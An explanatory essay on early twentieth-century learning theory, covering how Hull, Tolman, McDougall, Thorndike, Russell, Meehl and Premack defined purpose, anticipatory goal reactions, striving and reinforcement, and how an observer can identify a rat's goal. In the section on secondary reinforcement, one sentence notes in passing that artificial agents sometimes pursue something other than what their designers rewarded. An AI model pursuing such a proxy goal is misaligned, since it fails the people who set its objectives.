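# Behavioural tests of intent in learning theory: striving, anticipation and the reinforcing state of affairs

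## The problem of observing a purpose

Learning theory is the branch of psychology that studies how experience changes what an animal does. In the first decades of the twentieth century, several of its leading figures tried to state when an animal acts for the sake of a goal, in terms an observer could check. A simple case shows most of the difficulty. A hungry rat has learned to run down an alley to a box of food, and the experimenter then puts a barrier across the alley. The rat pushes at it, turns back, and takes a longer, familiar passage to the food. Most people who watched would say that the rat wanted the food and went round to get it, although all they saw was a change of route.

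William James, the most influential American psychologist of the 1890s, took the pursuit of future ends by a choice of means as the mark of a mind, so a change of route of this kind mattered a great deal to him. The chapter *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* reproduces his comparison of iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone slips a card in between, they stay stuck to it. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or finds a way round. Whether the filings' fixed path leads to the magnet depends on accident, whereas Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path as often as he must.

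Reaching the same end by different routes is a less strict mark of purpose than it seems. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Clark Hull (1937) quotes an analogy from the psychologist Albert Weiss. A raindrop falls from leaf to leaf, runs over or under the soil to a rill, then to a brook, a river and the sea. Its route changes with every obstacle, and virtually every drop reaches the sea, yet nobody supposes that it is trying to. One can answer that a drop in a hollow with no outlet stays there, as the filings do. Hull considered a harder variant, in which water sloshes back and forth in the hollow before it settles, rather like an animal that makes several attempts and gives up. He thought that resemblance alone could not decide such cases. In his view, two processes are essentially the same if they follow from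 the same principles by the same reasoning, so comparing them requires a theory of both.

### Why purpose troubled a science of behaviour

One difficulty is the order of events. The rat turns into the long passage before it eats, so if the eating explains the turn, a later event explains an earlier one. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), Hull asked how an organism can react to an event that does not yet exist and so cannot be a stimulus. The British-born psychologist William McDougall, in *The Hormic Psychology*, traced the reluctance to explain events by their outcomes to the history of physics. In his account, early students of nature still explained the motions of bodies by what the bodies desired, until Newton's mechanics predicted many of the same motions from mass, momentum and attraction, without reference to where they would lead. Explanation by earlier events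 alone then became the model for every science.

Statements about purpose also refer to something that nobody observes. The phrase "in order to get the food" seems to refer to a desire or foresight inside the rat. For this reason, John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, wanted psychology to study only overt behaviour. According to *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action* (Ayers, 1984), Watson held that observers could verify claims about what an animal did, but mostly disagreed about its states of consciousness and had no way to settle the matter.

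Behaviour can also have a goal that is never reached. If the experimenter has emptied the food box, the rat still runs, and it still seems right to say that it runs for food, even though it finds none. The purpose of behaviour therefore can't be defined as whatever the behaviour ends in. The empty box also makes the puzzle about time worse, because there is no future meal to cause the run. But it points towards a solution, since whatever explains the run must already be present while the rat is running. McDougall, Hull and Edward Tolman, the Berkeley psychologist who did most to bring purpose into behaviourism, all accepted this but disagreed about what is present.

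### The vocabulary of learning theory

A *stimulus* is an event that acts on an animal's senses, and a *response* is what the animal does as a result. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sight of the person who fed them because that sight had regularly come before food. An old response had become attached to a new stimulus. Edward Thorndike studied how animals learn new behaviour. He shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or lifted a latch, and found that acts followed by satisfaction became more likely to recur. He named this the law of effect.

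Hull dropped the reference to satisfaction. He used *reinforcing state of affairs* to mean a situation that strengthens the tendency to make the responses that occurred close to it in time, and *reinforcement* to mean that strengthening. For the rat, the situation is finding and eating food in the box. *Extinction* is the weakening of a response once reinforcement stops, as when the box stays empty day after day. A *drive* is a lasting bodily condition, such as hunger, which in Hull's theory supplies a constant internal stimulus throughout the run.

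Hull also asked that a theory give its critical terms *operational definitions*, which state what an observer must do or measure to apply a word. Ayers gives the example of hunger, which the experimenter can link to both the hours since the last meal and the animal's response to food. Such definitions can be circular. If the only sign that food reinforces is that the rat learns, then reinforcement cannot explain why the rat learns. Paul Meehl, discussing this charge in 1950, quotes the partial answer that a stimulus such as food that reinforces in one situation will also do so in other situations and with other animals. An experimenter who finds that food reinforces in one maze can therefore predict that it will do so in the next.

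To intend something is to have it as one's aim, while *intentionality* is the philosophers' name for a wider property, that of being about something. Every intention has intentionality, since it is about the thing intended, but so does a belief that the river has frozen or a fear of dogs, and neither of these is an intention. Edwin Holt, one of Tolman's teachers at Harvard, came near the wider notion when he wrote that behaviour has an "objective reference" to the environment which mere movement lacks. For example, a bird carrying twigs is building a nest, and one cannot describe what it is doing without mentioning the nest. Holt nevertheless expected a mechanical account to cover such cases. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Ayers quotes, later accused stimulus-response theorists of wanting to do away with every notion that involves intentionality. The accusation is particularly relevant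 to Hull, because he kept the word "intent" but used it for a small bodily reaction. Showing that a rat is seeking food does not by itself establish whether that reaction is about anything.

### Three positions on purpose

McDougall named his psychology "hormic", from a Greek word for urge, and claimed that active striving towards a goal is a fundamental category that no sequence of mechanical events can explain. He therefore wanted psychology to begin with human actions whose purposes we know at first hand and extend that understanding to animals, instead of building up from reflexes. He thought his colleagues resisted this approach because scientists had rightly stopped explaining natural events by a Creator's purposes, but had then mistakenly treated the purposes of living creatures as equally supernatural. He argued that ordinary purpose acts through foresight in the present, so it needs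 no cause in the future. The individual foresees a result as possible and as desirable or repugnant, and this foresight has its own causes in the history of the individual and the race.

He also insisted that striving does not aim at pleasure. People sometimes act when they clearly expect more pain than pleasure to follow, and he regarded the pleasures of pursuit as by-products of striving already under way.

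The reply about foresight is good, but it supports less than McDougall wanted. If a present act of foreseeing causes the behaviour, that act could itself be a mechanism. McDougall's case that it could not be relied on our familiarity with our own purposes and on what he saw as the poor prospects of mechanistic biology. He believed that August Weismann's account of heredity and evolution had broken down, and he welcomed a renewed interest in Lamarck, but later biology favoured Weismann over Lamarck.

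Tolman thought that an observer could identify purpose from behaviour without conceding anything to McDougall about mechanism. In his 1920 paper *Instinct and Purpose*, he applied this idea to Thorndike's cat. Hunger produces in the cat what Tolman called a determining adjustment, an internal state that makes a whole class of acts ready to occur. The cat squeezes, claws and bites, and each movement brings it up against another part of the cage, which triggers the next movement, until one happens to open the door. The cat goes out and eats, which removes the hunger and ends the adjustment. On this account, the adjustment is the purpose and the varied acts are the means. Tolman added that one could in principle predict the entire performance from the environment and the full condition of the animal.

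This account covers goals that the animal never reaches. The cat may collapse from exhaustion, or its bruises may frighten it so badly that it hides when the door opens, but it still had the purpose. Tolman counted a purpose as fulfilled only when an act that the adjustment released also removed the stimulus that had aroused the adjustment.

The idea came largely from the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, whose ethics course Tolman took at Harvard. McDougall's *Social Psychology* was required reading. Tolman wrote in his autobiography, reprinted in Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), that the course gave him the main concepts he had kept ever since. In a 1918 paper, Perry had found purpose in the way the cat learns, selecting the act that works over repeated trials and dropping the others. Tolman thought one trial was enough, because a cat that hits about until it gets out is acting in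 order to get out, even if it never improves.

By the time of *Behaviorism and purpose* (1925), Tolman had a formula for what the observer looks for, a "persistence until character" (quoted by Ayers). The observer makes small changes to the objects between the animal and its supposed goal, and if the behaviour readjusts to reach the same end, there is purpose in it. Tolman's student D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a flooded maze to food, then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. Wading involves different movements and sensations, yet after a single run the rats did as well as before, so they must have learned more than a chain of swimming strokes. They may have expected food at the end, but the result also fits rats that had merely learned which way to turn at each corner.

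Thorndike's cat raises another doubt about inferring purposes from behaviour. Tolman spoke of its "food-getting" adjustment, but Thorndike, in the description Tolman quotes, remarked that the cat paid little attention to the food outside and seemed simply to be struggling against confinement. Escaping would give the cat both food and freedom, so an observer cannot tell from the clawing alone which it was after.

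Hull agreed with Tolman that purposive behaviour is real and with Weiss that it is ultimately physical, but complained that Weiss had never shown how the physics produces the behaviour. To derive purposive behaviour himself, Hull 1937 address sets out six postulates about the persistence of a stimulus in the nervous system, the conditions of association, the marks of reinforcement, extinction, forgetting, and the internal stimuli that an animal's own movements produce. None of them mentions purpose or consciousness. From these postulates and operational definitions of terms such as "striving" and "goal", he deduced thirteen theorems in the manner of Euclid. The twelfth is that organisms of a certain kind will strive to bring about reinforcing situations. Its proof concerns an animal much like the rat at the barrier.

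Hull had already answered the puzzle about the future in 1930. When an animal reacts to each event in a regular series, every reaction also produces an internal stimulus, the feel of the movement, which coincides with the next outside event. Through association, this internal stimulus comes to evoke the next reaction on its own. After some repetitions, the first event can set off the whole series of reactions even if the other events never happen. The reactions can also run faster than the outside events, so that the last one, perhaps a leap away from danger, comes before the danger does. The animal is responding to a present stimulus inside its own body, which substitutes for the outside event because of past experience with events of the same kind.

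Hull's substitute stimulus plays the role of McDougall's foreseeing without a purposive principle. If Hull's deductions hold, McDougall was wrong to say that no mechanical account could yield goal-seeking behaviour. Whether rats actually work this way depends on whether the postulates are true. Tolman distrusted the central postulate because he could not see how a past reduction of need could act backwards to strengthen only the nerve connections that had been active last. In Thorndike's version, he said, pleasure was shot at the animal "as from a squirt gun". McDougall's followers could also object that Hull had derived only the outward pattern of striving and called it striving. Hull's usual reply to anyone who thought mind indispensable was to challenge them to derive a rival set of theorems from mental postulates, and he knew of nobody who had. He conceded that none of his own theorems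 extended to moral responsibility.

### The order of the tests

An observer can continue studying the rat without first choosing among these theories. The detour has several possible explanations, and the observer can exclude them one at a time with suitable changes to the experiment.

The observer names the candidate goal, the state of affairs that the rat is supposedly after, before the trial starts. If the observer instead waited to see where the rat ended up and called that place its goal, a raindrop would have a goal by the same method. The observer then blocks the rat's path. A rat with only a fixed chain of movements would keep pushing at the barrier or stop, so a successful detour is evidence against a fixed chain. But a rat could also make the detour without anticipating this particular food, if hunger makes it active and a second old habit takes over when the first fails.

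To deal with that possibility, the experimenter changes the goal object, for instance by putting a different but acceptable food in the box. Hunger alone gives the rat no reason to refuse it, so if the rat does refuse, or searches about, it was prepared for the missing food. Even so, the preparation may have accompanied the run without controlling it. People who drive to the office out of habit on a day off may still have the office in mind on the way. The remaining tests therefore change what the action is worth or what it causes. The experimenter either makes the food unwanted and watches whether the rat still sets out, before it can learn anything from tasting the food again, or arranges for the food to come whether or not the rat runs. A habit, meaning a response that the situation triggers whatever its outcome is now worth, should carry on as before. These tests also have to come last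 for a practical reason, because the experimenter must know which outcome to make unwanted.

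## How Hull defined intent, striving and success

Hull defined nearly all his purposive terms in terms of one small reaction. He supposed that a hungry rat placed at the entrance of a maze it has learned begins to salivate and make slight chewing movements while the food is still several turns away. These reactions are part of eating, but the rat can perform them without food. Hull called the full response to the food the *goal reaction*, R_G, and the part that comes early the *anticipatory goal reaction*, r_G. In the 1937 address he identified r_G with intent. In his sense of the words, whether an animal strives, succeeds, fails or is disappointed depends on r_G and on whether the rest of the goal reaction follows it.

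### Where the idea came from

Gondra (2009), in *Neoconductismo y Teoría de la Gestalt*, traced the idea through Hull's private notebooks. In November 1926 Hull was trying to explain why habits become shorter with practice. He thought hunger, which lasts from the start of the run to the meal, forms its strongest link with the last act, so that act tends to come too soon. In a maze, the sights of the alleys keep the intermediate acts in order. But chewing and salivating do not interfere with running, so they can begin as early as the entrance.

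In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms*, four years later, Hull used invented numbers to work out the competition. He defined a purpose as any stimulus that persists through a whole series of acts. Hunger cramps were his typical case, though he thought a steady red light or a continuous grip on a handle would also serve. Suppose an animal has just performed the first act of a series. The feel of that act prompts the second act with a strength of 2 units, and the persisting stimulus adds another 2, for a total of 4. The persisting stimulus prompts the fifth and last act with a strength of 5, so the animal skips to the end. Hull used this to explain why someone who has once worked out 49 × 67 on paper can later answer 3283 at once.

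In the 1930 paper, Hull also introduced the *pure stimulus act*, an act whose only function is to provide the stimulus for another act. People who button a coat with one hand can seldom say offhand which finger goes through the buttonhole. If they may not touch the coat, the hand often goes through the motions in the air, and then they can answer. Because such movements serve only as stimuli, they can shrink. Hull cited some cats that Thorndike let out of a box only when they licked themselves. With practice, the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head and one or two strokes of the tongue.

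According to Gondra, Hull put these ideas together in the spring and summer of 1930, after studying John Dashiell's work on how rats find their way through mazes. The Gestalt psychologists, the main critics of stimulus-response theory, held that an animal knows where the goal is and feels drawn to it. Hull thought that a scientist could not settle for a metaphor of attraction, especially one in which the goal seemed to act backwards in time. On 25 May he noted that the goal reaction might be a pure stimulus act that had moved to the beginning of the run. By July or August he had concluded that a fraction of the reaction would be enough. In 1931 he published the idea, claiming that this fractional reaction, r_G, gave behaviour a more specific direction than a drive could, and that it was the behaviourist's equivalent of the ideas that guide voluntary action.

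### Deriving the anticipatory goal reaction

By the time of the address, Hull had turned this into a formal deduction. Four of his six postulates do the work:

- A stimulus leaves a trace in the nervous system that fades gradually after the stimulus has stopped.
- If an act repeatedly coincides with a trace, while a drive is active and close in time to a reinforcing state of affairs, the trace acquires the power to evoke the act. The link is stronger the nearer the act is to the reinforcement.
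- A characteristic pairing of stimulus and reaction, such as food and eating, marks each reinforcing state. Experimenters must find out by observation which pairing goes with which drive.
- Every act produces an internal stimulus of its own, such as the feel of the muscles moving.

The other two postulates concern loss. An act that goes unreinforced or is blocked becomes weaker, and much of the weakening spreads to other tendencies active at about the same time. Both learning and this kind of unlearning fade with time, though never completely.

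Hull's definitions build on his ninth theorem, which can be illustrated by a rat that runs down an alley, turns left, and pushes through a flap into a box, where it eats. Because the feel of running coincides with the start of the left turn and food follows soon afterwards, the feel of running comes to evoke the turn. In the same way, the feel of turning comes to evoke the push. Hunger is present throughout, so it comes to evoke all these acts to some degree, most strongly eating, which is closest to the reinforcement.

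For the tenth theorem Hull added one assumption, that the goal reaction has two parts. The larger part, taking and swallowing the food, needs the food and is incompatible with running. The smaller part, r_G, needs no food and can go on while the rat runs. The derivation then has five steps:

1. Hunger has acquired the power to evoke eating, and r_G is a part of eating, so hunger can also evoke r_G.
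2. The rat is hungry from the start, so r_G occurs throughout the run.
3. Like any act, r_G produces an internal stimulus, which Hull wrote s_G. The feel of salivating and chewing therefore accompanies the running, the turning and the pushing.
4. Food follows each time, so s_G acquires the power to evoke all three acts.
5. On later runs s_G helps to bring about the acts, the acts bring the rat to the food, and the food evokes the whole goal reaction.

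In symbols, with S_D for the hunger stimulus, the sequence is S_D → r_G → s_G → run, turn, push → food → R_G. Part of the eating response (r_G) thus tends to lead to food, which makes the full response (R_G) possible.

The proof does not explain how the rat gets the acts in the right order. The stimulus s_G is linked to all three acts at once, most strongly to the push at the flap, so by itself it would favour pushing before the rat had left the start. The sight of the alley and the feel of the previous movement must determine which act comes next. r_G adds strength to the whole set of acts. This makes little difference in a maze with one route and one kind of food, since hunger supports the same set. It matters more when a hungry rat can choose between several foods or places.

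Hunger alone is a poor trigger for r_G when a rat has eaten mash in one maze and seeds in another. The rat is hungry in both, so hunger should evoke the beginnings of both ways of eating wherever it is. Hull (1934), in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, had already described how the sights and smells at the start of a maze also come to evoke r_G, which could help. Experimenters often reported that a rat gropes slowly about a new maze until it has found the food, and soon afterwards moves briskly, as if it were going somewhere. In the second part of that paper, Hull (1934) explained this change by saying that r_G had become attached to the starting point.

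The derivation gives Hull a fuller answer to the puzzle of how a future event can seem to cause present behaviour than the defensive leap he had considered in 1930. Earlier meals, rather than the one at the end of today's run, help to cause today's left turn. They gave hunger the power to evoke r_G, and the feel of r_G during the run helps to produce the turn, so each cause comes before its effect. This explanation also holds when the experimenter has emptied the box, because r_G depends only on past meals and present hunger.

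This solution limits what an animal can intend. A rat can strive for a food only if it has eaten that food or something very like it, because otherwise it has no r_G for it. People, however, set out to see cities they have never visited. Hull did not claim that his theorems covered all human purposes, but a general account of intent would have to explain such cases, and r_G as he derived it does not.

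### The definitions

The address has eighteen definitions. The ten in the table define the terms related to purpose, and each uses only r_G, R_G and the terms above it.

| Term | Hull's definition, in paraphrase | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing state of affairs | A situation that strengthens the link between a stimulus trace and an act that occurred together shortly before or after it | The postulate about association |
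| Frustration | A situation in which the act that the stimuli usually evoke cannot take place | The postulate about extinction |
| Seeking | Varied acts after frustration, all under the influence of one drive | Frustration |
| Anticipation | r_G is active throughout the acts that lead to a state of affairs | r_G |
| Direction | r_G is present throughout the acts and, as a stimulus, also tends to evoke acts that lead to the full R_G | r_G and R_G |
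| Striving | Varied sequences of acts after frustration, all directed by one r_G to the same reinforcing state of affairs | Frustration, direction, reinforcing state |
| Goal | The reinforcing state of affairs towards which r_G may direct a sequence of acts | Direction, reinforcing state |
| Success | Striving that ends with the full R_G | Striving |
| Failure | Striving that ends without the full R_G | Striving |
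| Disappointment | A weakened reaction to one reinforcing situation, after acts directed to a different one have failed, where both serve the same drive | Direction, failure, reinforcing state |

Hull introduced intent in his definition of striving, where he put r_G in brackets after the word "intent". He did not give intent a separate entry.

Some consequences of Hull's definitions are odd by ordinary standards. Success is the end of striving, and striving occurs only after frustration, so a rat that runs unhindered to its food and eats has not succeeded. Its act is still *correct*, because Hull called an act correct if it results in reinforcement and *incorrect* if it results in extinction, whether or not the animal met an obstacle.

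Success also depends on the animal's reaction, and the state of the world matters only through its effect on that reaction. Suppose a rat gets round a barrier and finds seeds where there used to be mash. The seeds would satisfy its hunger, but if the rat has to eat them differently, its full reaction to mash does not occur and the striving has failed. The rat may then hardly touch the seeds, because the weakening of its reaction to mash spreads to its reaction to seeds. Hull derived this disappointment in his eleventh theorem.

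Hull distinguished disappointment from *discouragement*, in which failed attempts at one act weaken the tendency to perform another. Discouragement requires no r_G, so it can occur in an animal that expects nothing in particular. In his sixth theorem, an animal repeats a wrong move so often that the weakening spreads to the right move, which was already weak, and disables it. The animal then gives up, although the correct act was in its repertoire.

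### Seeking and striving

Seeking and striving differ in the same way. Suppose that the flap into the food box has jammed. The rat pushes at it repeatedly because pushing is its strongest tendency, but each failure weakens that tendency until another, perhaps scratching at the edge of the flap, is stronger. The rat then scratches, though nothing outside it has changed. Since these varied acts share a drive, the rat is seeking. Hull derived this spontaneous variation in his fourth theorem, and remarked that many people since the Middle Ages had thought it inconceivable without consciousness. His proof uses competing habits, a drive and extinction, but not r_G.

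A striving rat also changes what it does when something blocks it, and its pushes and scratches might look exactly like those of a seeking rat. Hull distinguished the two by what the alternative acts have in common. In seeking, they share only hunger, which can support any act that has led to food of any kind. In striving, they share r_G, and each leads to the particular food for which r_G prepares the rat. Watching the rat at the flap cannot show whether it is seeking or striving, so the observer must also change the goal object.

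### Anticipation and direction

In Hull's sense, an animal anticipates a meal if r_G is active throughout the acts that lead to it. For the acts to be directed to the meal, r_G must also help to evoke them. A rat that salivated all the way to the food box would be anticipating the food, but its running would not be directed to the food if it were evoked entirely by the alley walls and the feel of its own legs.

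In Hull's theory, anticipation can occur without direction early in training, but after enough practice both should be present. Once r_G accompanies a run that ends in food, the postulate about association guarantees that s_G will acquire some power over the running. Because this inference depends on the postulate, saliva recorded during the run is evidence of anticipation, but someone who doubts Hull's account of learning has no reason to accept it as evidence of direction as well.

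Even if the postulate is true, the amount of direction may be small. Hunger and s_G are both present at every step and both have links to every act, so either might be the main cause of the rat's running. To separate them, an experimenter would have to alter r_G while leaving hunger unchanged, and see whether the running changes.

### Whether the definitions are operational

Hull wanted definitions that an observer could apply, and he provided them for some terms. An experimenter can tell whether an act is correct by seeing whether it extinguishes, and can check for the varied acts, obstacle and drive that the definition of seeking requires. But the definitions of anticipation, direction, striving, success, failure and disappointment all refer to r_G, which is much harder to observe.

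Part of r_G is measurable, since Pavlov's laboratory had collected saliva for years. Hull pointed out in 1934 that the amount and quality of anticipatory saliva vary widely with the situation, as they must if r_G is to distinguish one goal from another. But he admitted that such reactions were "very imperfectly known", and supposed that there were many others of various kinds, some of them hidden. He thought that even the sight of a pattern of light might evoke a characteristic reaction that nobody had detected. In 1930 he had even thought it conceivable, though hardly probable, that a pure stimulus act could shrink to nothing and leave only a trace in the nerves, and he believed that his hypothesis would fit that case too.

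If r_G can be that small, an experimenter will usually infer it from the detours and refusals it is supposed to explain. Calling a detour "striving" then adds little to a description of it, and Hull's definition of striving faces the same charge of circularity as his account of reinforcement.

Hull replied that science constantly uses assumptions that nobody can check directly, and tests them by their consequences. In his example, nobody could directly observe that the planets moved as Copernicus supposed, but if they did, Venus should show phases like the moon's, and Galileo saw those phases through his telescope. Hull held systems of psychology to the same standard. He considered a system probably true if its theorems agreed with observation, false if they disagreed, and scientifically meaningless if nobody could tell whether they agreed.

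Hull accepted results that counted against his own theory by this standard. His *The Conflicting Psychologies of Learning* (1935) contains a smaller system about memorising lists of nonsense syllables. From its postulates he deduced that people would remember the middle of a half-learned list better a short while after practice than immediately after it, contrary to the ordinary expectation that memory fades. A later experiment confirmed this. He also deduced that when people learned a list without breaks, caffeine would reduce the extra difficulty of the middle. In his experiment, that difficulty was slightly greater with caffeine, and he concluded that at least one postulate was presumably wrong.

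The reply defends r_G well as a hypothesis. It supports Hull's claim to have operational definitions less well, because it makes "striving" a theoretical term that an observer can apply to a rat only by relying on the rest of the theory. A detour is then evidence that the rat has an r_G, but it does not by itself satisfy the definition of striving.

The 1937 theorems are also harder to refute than those about syllables. In the fourth theorem, an animal whose first act fails tries another if the alternative is strong enough to survive the spreading effects of extinction. In the sixth, the animal gives up because the alternative is too weak. Either outcome fits the system unless the experimenter has measured the strengths beforehand, and the address gives no scale for doing so. Hull considered the sixth theorem an especially significant test because nobody had yet done the experiment, but without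 such measurements, a rat that persisted would not have refuted it.

Hull spent much of his later career trying to make his theory quantitative. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, he described his 1936 address (published in 1937) as using a much abbreviated set of postulates. By 1949 he had eighteen, many of them equations. In one, each reinforcement strengthens a habit by a smaller amount than the last, so its strength approaches a ceiling. He expected to have to revise these postulates as well.

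### What Hull said about consciousness

Hull did not deny that consciousness exists. He claimed that it has no *logical priority*, meaning that one need not assume it to deduce the behaviour. He had left it out because he had found no theorem that would be easier to prove with it. If anyone met his challenge to derive a rival system from mental postulates, he thought psychology should accept consciousness into its theory at once. Until then, he considered it a poor starting point because it needed explaining itself.

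Hull also had a theory about why so many people insisted on starting with consciousness. Medieval Christianity controlled conduct by promising rewards and punishments after death, which required something that would survive the body. For the punishment to be just, whatever survived must also have caused the conduct. Hull thought that psychologists had inherited this picture of consciousness without knowing its origin. He may have been right about the history, but a belief with a theological origin can still be true, so the history doesn't support the argument that no theorem needs consciousness.

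If Hull's deductions are valid, a creature that satisfies his six postulates will behave as the thirteen theorems predict, whether or not it experiences anything. The behaviour is therefore not proof of experience, but this leaves open whether rats have experiences and whether those experiences are related to the processes Hull described.

His remarks about r_G leave a similar question open. People usually say that the trained rat believes a left turn will lead to food. *Clark Hull*, a teaching text from the University of Texas at El Paso, presents r_G as a behaviourist's way of combating such talk of beliefs and expectations. Hull himself was more accommodating in 1937, when he believed that the anticipatory goal reaction was "the physical basis of expectation, of intent, of purpose, and of guiding ideas". A physical basis for expectation might be all there is to expecting, or it might be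 the bodily part of something that also has a mental side. His definitions treat r_G and intent as the same thing, but his deductions would follow equally well on either reading.

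## Deciding which state of affairs is the goal

An observer who names the candidate goal only after the trial can make a claim about purpose fit any behaviour. If the rat at the barrier turns back, wanders about and falls asleep in a corner, the observer could say that it was striving for the corner by a roundabout route. If the observer had named the food as the goal beforehand, the same behaviour would count as a failure to reach it.

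### Approaching, learning and stopping

Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and preserve. He did not think anyone could work out what satisfies an animal from what is good for it, since overeating and drunkenness satisfy many people, so one has to watch what the animal does. The first half of his definition is weak by itself, because a rat also does nothing to avoid the colour of the walls. The second half helps an observer more, because it requires the animal to act to attain and preserve the state.

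Hull used learning to identify goals. He treated a goal as a reinforcing state of affairs, so an observer can find it by checking which acts have become stronger and what regularly followed them.

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined a *behaviour-cycle* as a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts it. The *purpose* of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet, and the animal *desires* that result while the cycle lasts. For example, a hungry animal is restless, sniffs about, goes to places where it has often found food, eats, and may then go to sleep.

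Russell thought that discomfort drives a hungry animal's behaviour, and that the animal need not have any thought of food. Similarly, a bird building its first nest can hardly foresee the young it will raise there. He extended the account to people. In his view, they often discover what they want only by finding out what ends their discomfort, so they can be wrong about their own desires. He credited his definitions of discomfort and pleasure to Thorndike, but *Russell and Behaviorism* (2022) points out that Russell made them properties of mental occurrences, which Thorndike's definitions do not mention.

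### The rat in the goal box

These approaches can give different answers even in a simple case. A hungry rat runs down an alley into a box, finds mash and eats until it is full. Its goal might have been the food, the eating, the box or the end of its hunger. The rat reaches all of these within a few minutes, so it is easy to treat them as one thing.

The food is a good candidate for the goal by Thorndike's definition if the rat stays with it and follows it when someone moves it. But if the box is dark and sheltered, the rat may also go there and stay when there is no food, which would make the box a satisfier too.

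Hull's 1937 postulates suggest that the goal is the food and the eating taken together, because he treated that pairing as the mark of a reinforcing state. He later traced reinforcement to the reduction of a drive, which suggests that the goal is the end of hunger. The box can also become a goal through *secondary reinforcement*, in which something that has regularly accompanied a reinforcer becomes reinforcing itself. A rat may then seek the box for its own sake, much as artificial agents sometimes pursue something other than what their designers rewarded.

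For Russell, which state of affairs is the goal depends on where the cycle of behaviour ends. If the running is a complete cycle, it ends when the rat reaches the food, and reaching the food is the purpose. If the cycle includes the meal, it ends when the rat is full, and the purpose is the end of hunger. Baumann notes in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (2020) that the behaviour itself does not seem to settle whether there was one long cycle or an interrupted cycle followed by a complete one.

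An experimenter can separate some of the candidate goals. In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), Meehl imagined a Martian who has never needed or enjoyed anything, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat comes to turn right nearly every time. Each right turn twists its body to the right and brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also puts the rat in a box made of knotty wood, which contains a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these things one at a time with a series of rats. Meehl was confident that, within wide limits, the rats would go wherever the seeds were, and that without the seeds they would develop no preference.

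The seeds do not always work. On days when the preference breaks down, the rat often hardly eats them, and how much it eats depends mostly on when it last had food. The Martian's finding about sunflower seeds therefore applies only to a rat that has gone some time without eating, say 23 hours.

His method rules out the wall and the wooden box. It doesn't separate the seeds from the eating or from the relief of hunger, because these occur together on every successful run. To separate them, he would have to test parts of the meal separately. Food put into the stomach through a tube would relieve hunger without eating, and something sweet but not nourishing would let the rat eat and stay hungry. If rats learned to turn right for one of these and not for the other, he could tell which part of the meal reinforced the turn.

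### Whether the law of effect is circular

Hull identifies goals by reinforcement, a concept that critics had long suspected explains nothing. The psychologist Leo Postman, whom Meehl quotes at length, summarized the critics' version of Thorndike's law: "The animal does what it does because it does it". Postman thought this was not entirely fair, but he complained that Thorndike and his associates had not seriously tried to show that their rewards were satisfying, except by showing that animals learned from them. Ernest Hilgard, who wrote a standard textbook on learning, replied that Thorndike had defined satisfiers by seeking and avoiding, which an observer can check before any learning takes place. This reply defends Thorndike's definition, but not the experimental practice Postman criticized. It also doesn't help Hull, whose definition refers only to the strengthening of responses.

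Meehl's defence covers definitions like Hull's. Defining "reinforcer" doesn't guarantee that reinforcers exist, just as defining "unicorn" doesn't guarantee that unicorns do. Sunflower seeds strengthen right turns, but this is a discovery that might have been false. The Martian then finds that the seeds also strengthen pressing levers, pulling chains and rolling marbles. Meehl called a reinforcer *trans-situational* if it strengthens every response that the animal is able to learn, and he called the claim that all reinforcers are trans-situational the *Weak Law of Effect*.

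One could refute the Weak Law by finding something that strengthens one response but not another that the animal is known to be able to learn. Meehl allowed for cases in which a more powerful response gets in the way. For example, he thought it would be next to impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box in return for food. He distinguished the Weak Law from a *Strong Law*, that learning never strengthens a response without a trans-situational reinforcer. The Strong Law was still in dispute, and his defence did not depend on it.

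If the Weak Law is roughly true, "the rat turned right because it had found seeds there" is an ordinary explanation. Meehl compared it to explaining a patient's symptoms by the tuberculosis bacillus, which doctors know from other patients to cause such symptoms. The law also lets an observer choose a candidate goal before any rat has run the maze. If a certain mash made hungry rats press a lever last week, the observer can name that mash as the candidate.

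### Premack and the relativity of reinforcement

The Weak Law treats food as a reinforcer for a hungry rat whatever the rat has to do to get it. The American psychologist David Premack argued that reinforcement depends on a comparison between two activities. In an experiment published in 1962, he gave rats water to drink and a wheel to run in, and varied which of the two they had been deprived of. When the rats ran more than they drank, he got them to drink more by making the wheel available only after drinking, and when they drank more than they ran, he got the same rats to run more by making water depend on running. His general rule was that an activity reinforces any other that the animal would do less of if it were free to do either.

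Meehl could have accepted the reversal, because he always tied a reinforcer to a schedule of deprivation, and Premack had changed the schedule. Meehl's Weak Law and Premack's rule conflict when the schedule stays the same. Suppose a rat, left to itself, spends most time eating, less time running and least time drinking. Premack's rule implies that running will reinforce drinking but not eating. Under the Weak Law, anything that reinforces drinking should also reinforce eating, provided the rat can learn to eat more. If Premack is right, the Weak Law is false as it stands. Meehl had said in advance that exceptions would not be very serious as long as psychologists could find a pattern in them, and Premack's rule offers one.

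Premack's rule also supplies the measure Postman had asked for, one that does not depend on the learning experiment. An observer can time how long the rat spends on each activity when it is free to choose, and predict from this which activity will reinforce which. The prediction holds only if the rat is in the same state of deprivation when it is timed and when it is tested. The rule compares activities, so on Premack's view the reinforcer in the goal box is the eating, and the mash matters because the rat can eat it.

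### Wittgenstein's punch

Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had studied under Russell, objected to definitions like Russell's in a passage that Baumann quotes. Someone wants to eat an apple, and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite. If the object of a desire is whatever ends it, then he had wanted the punch.

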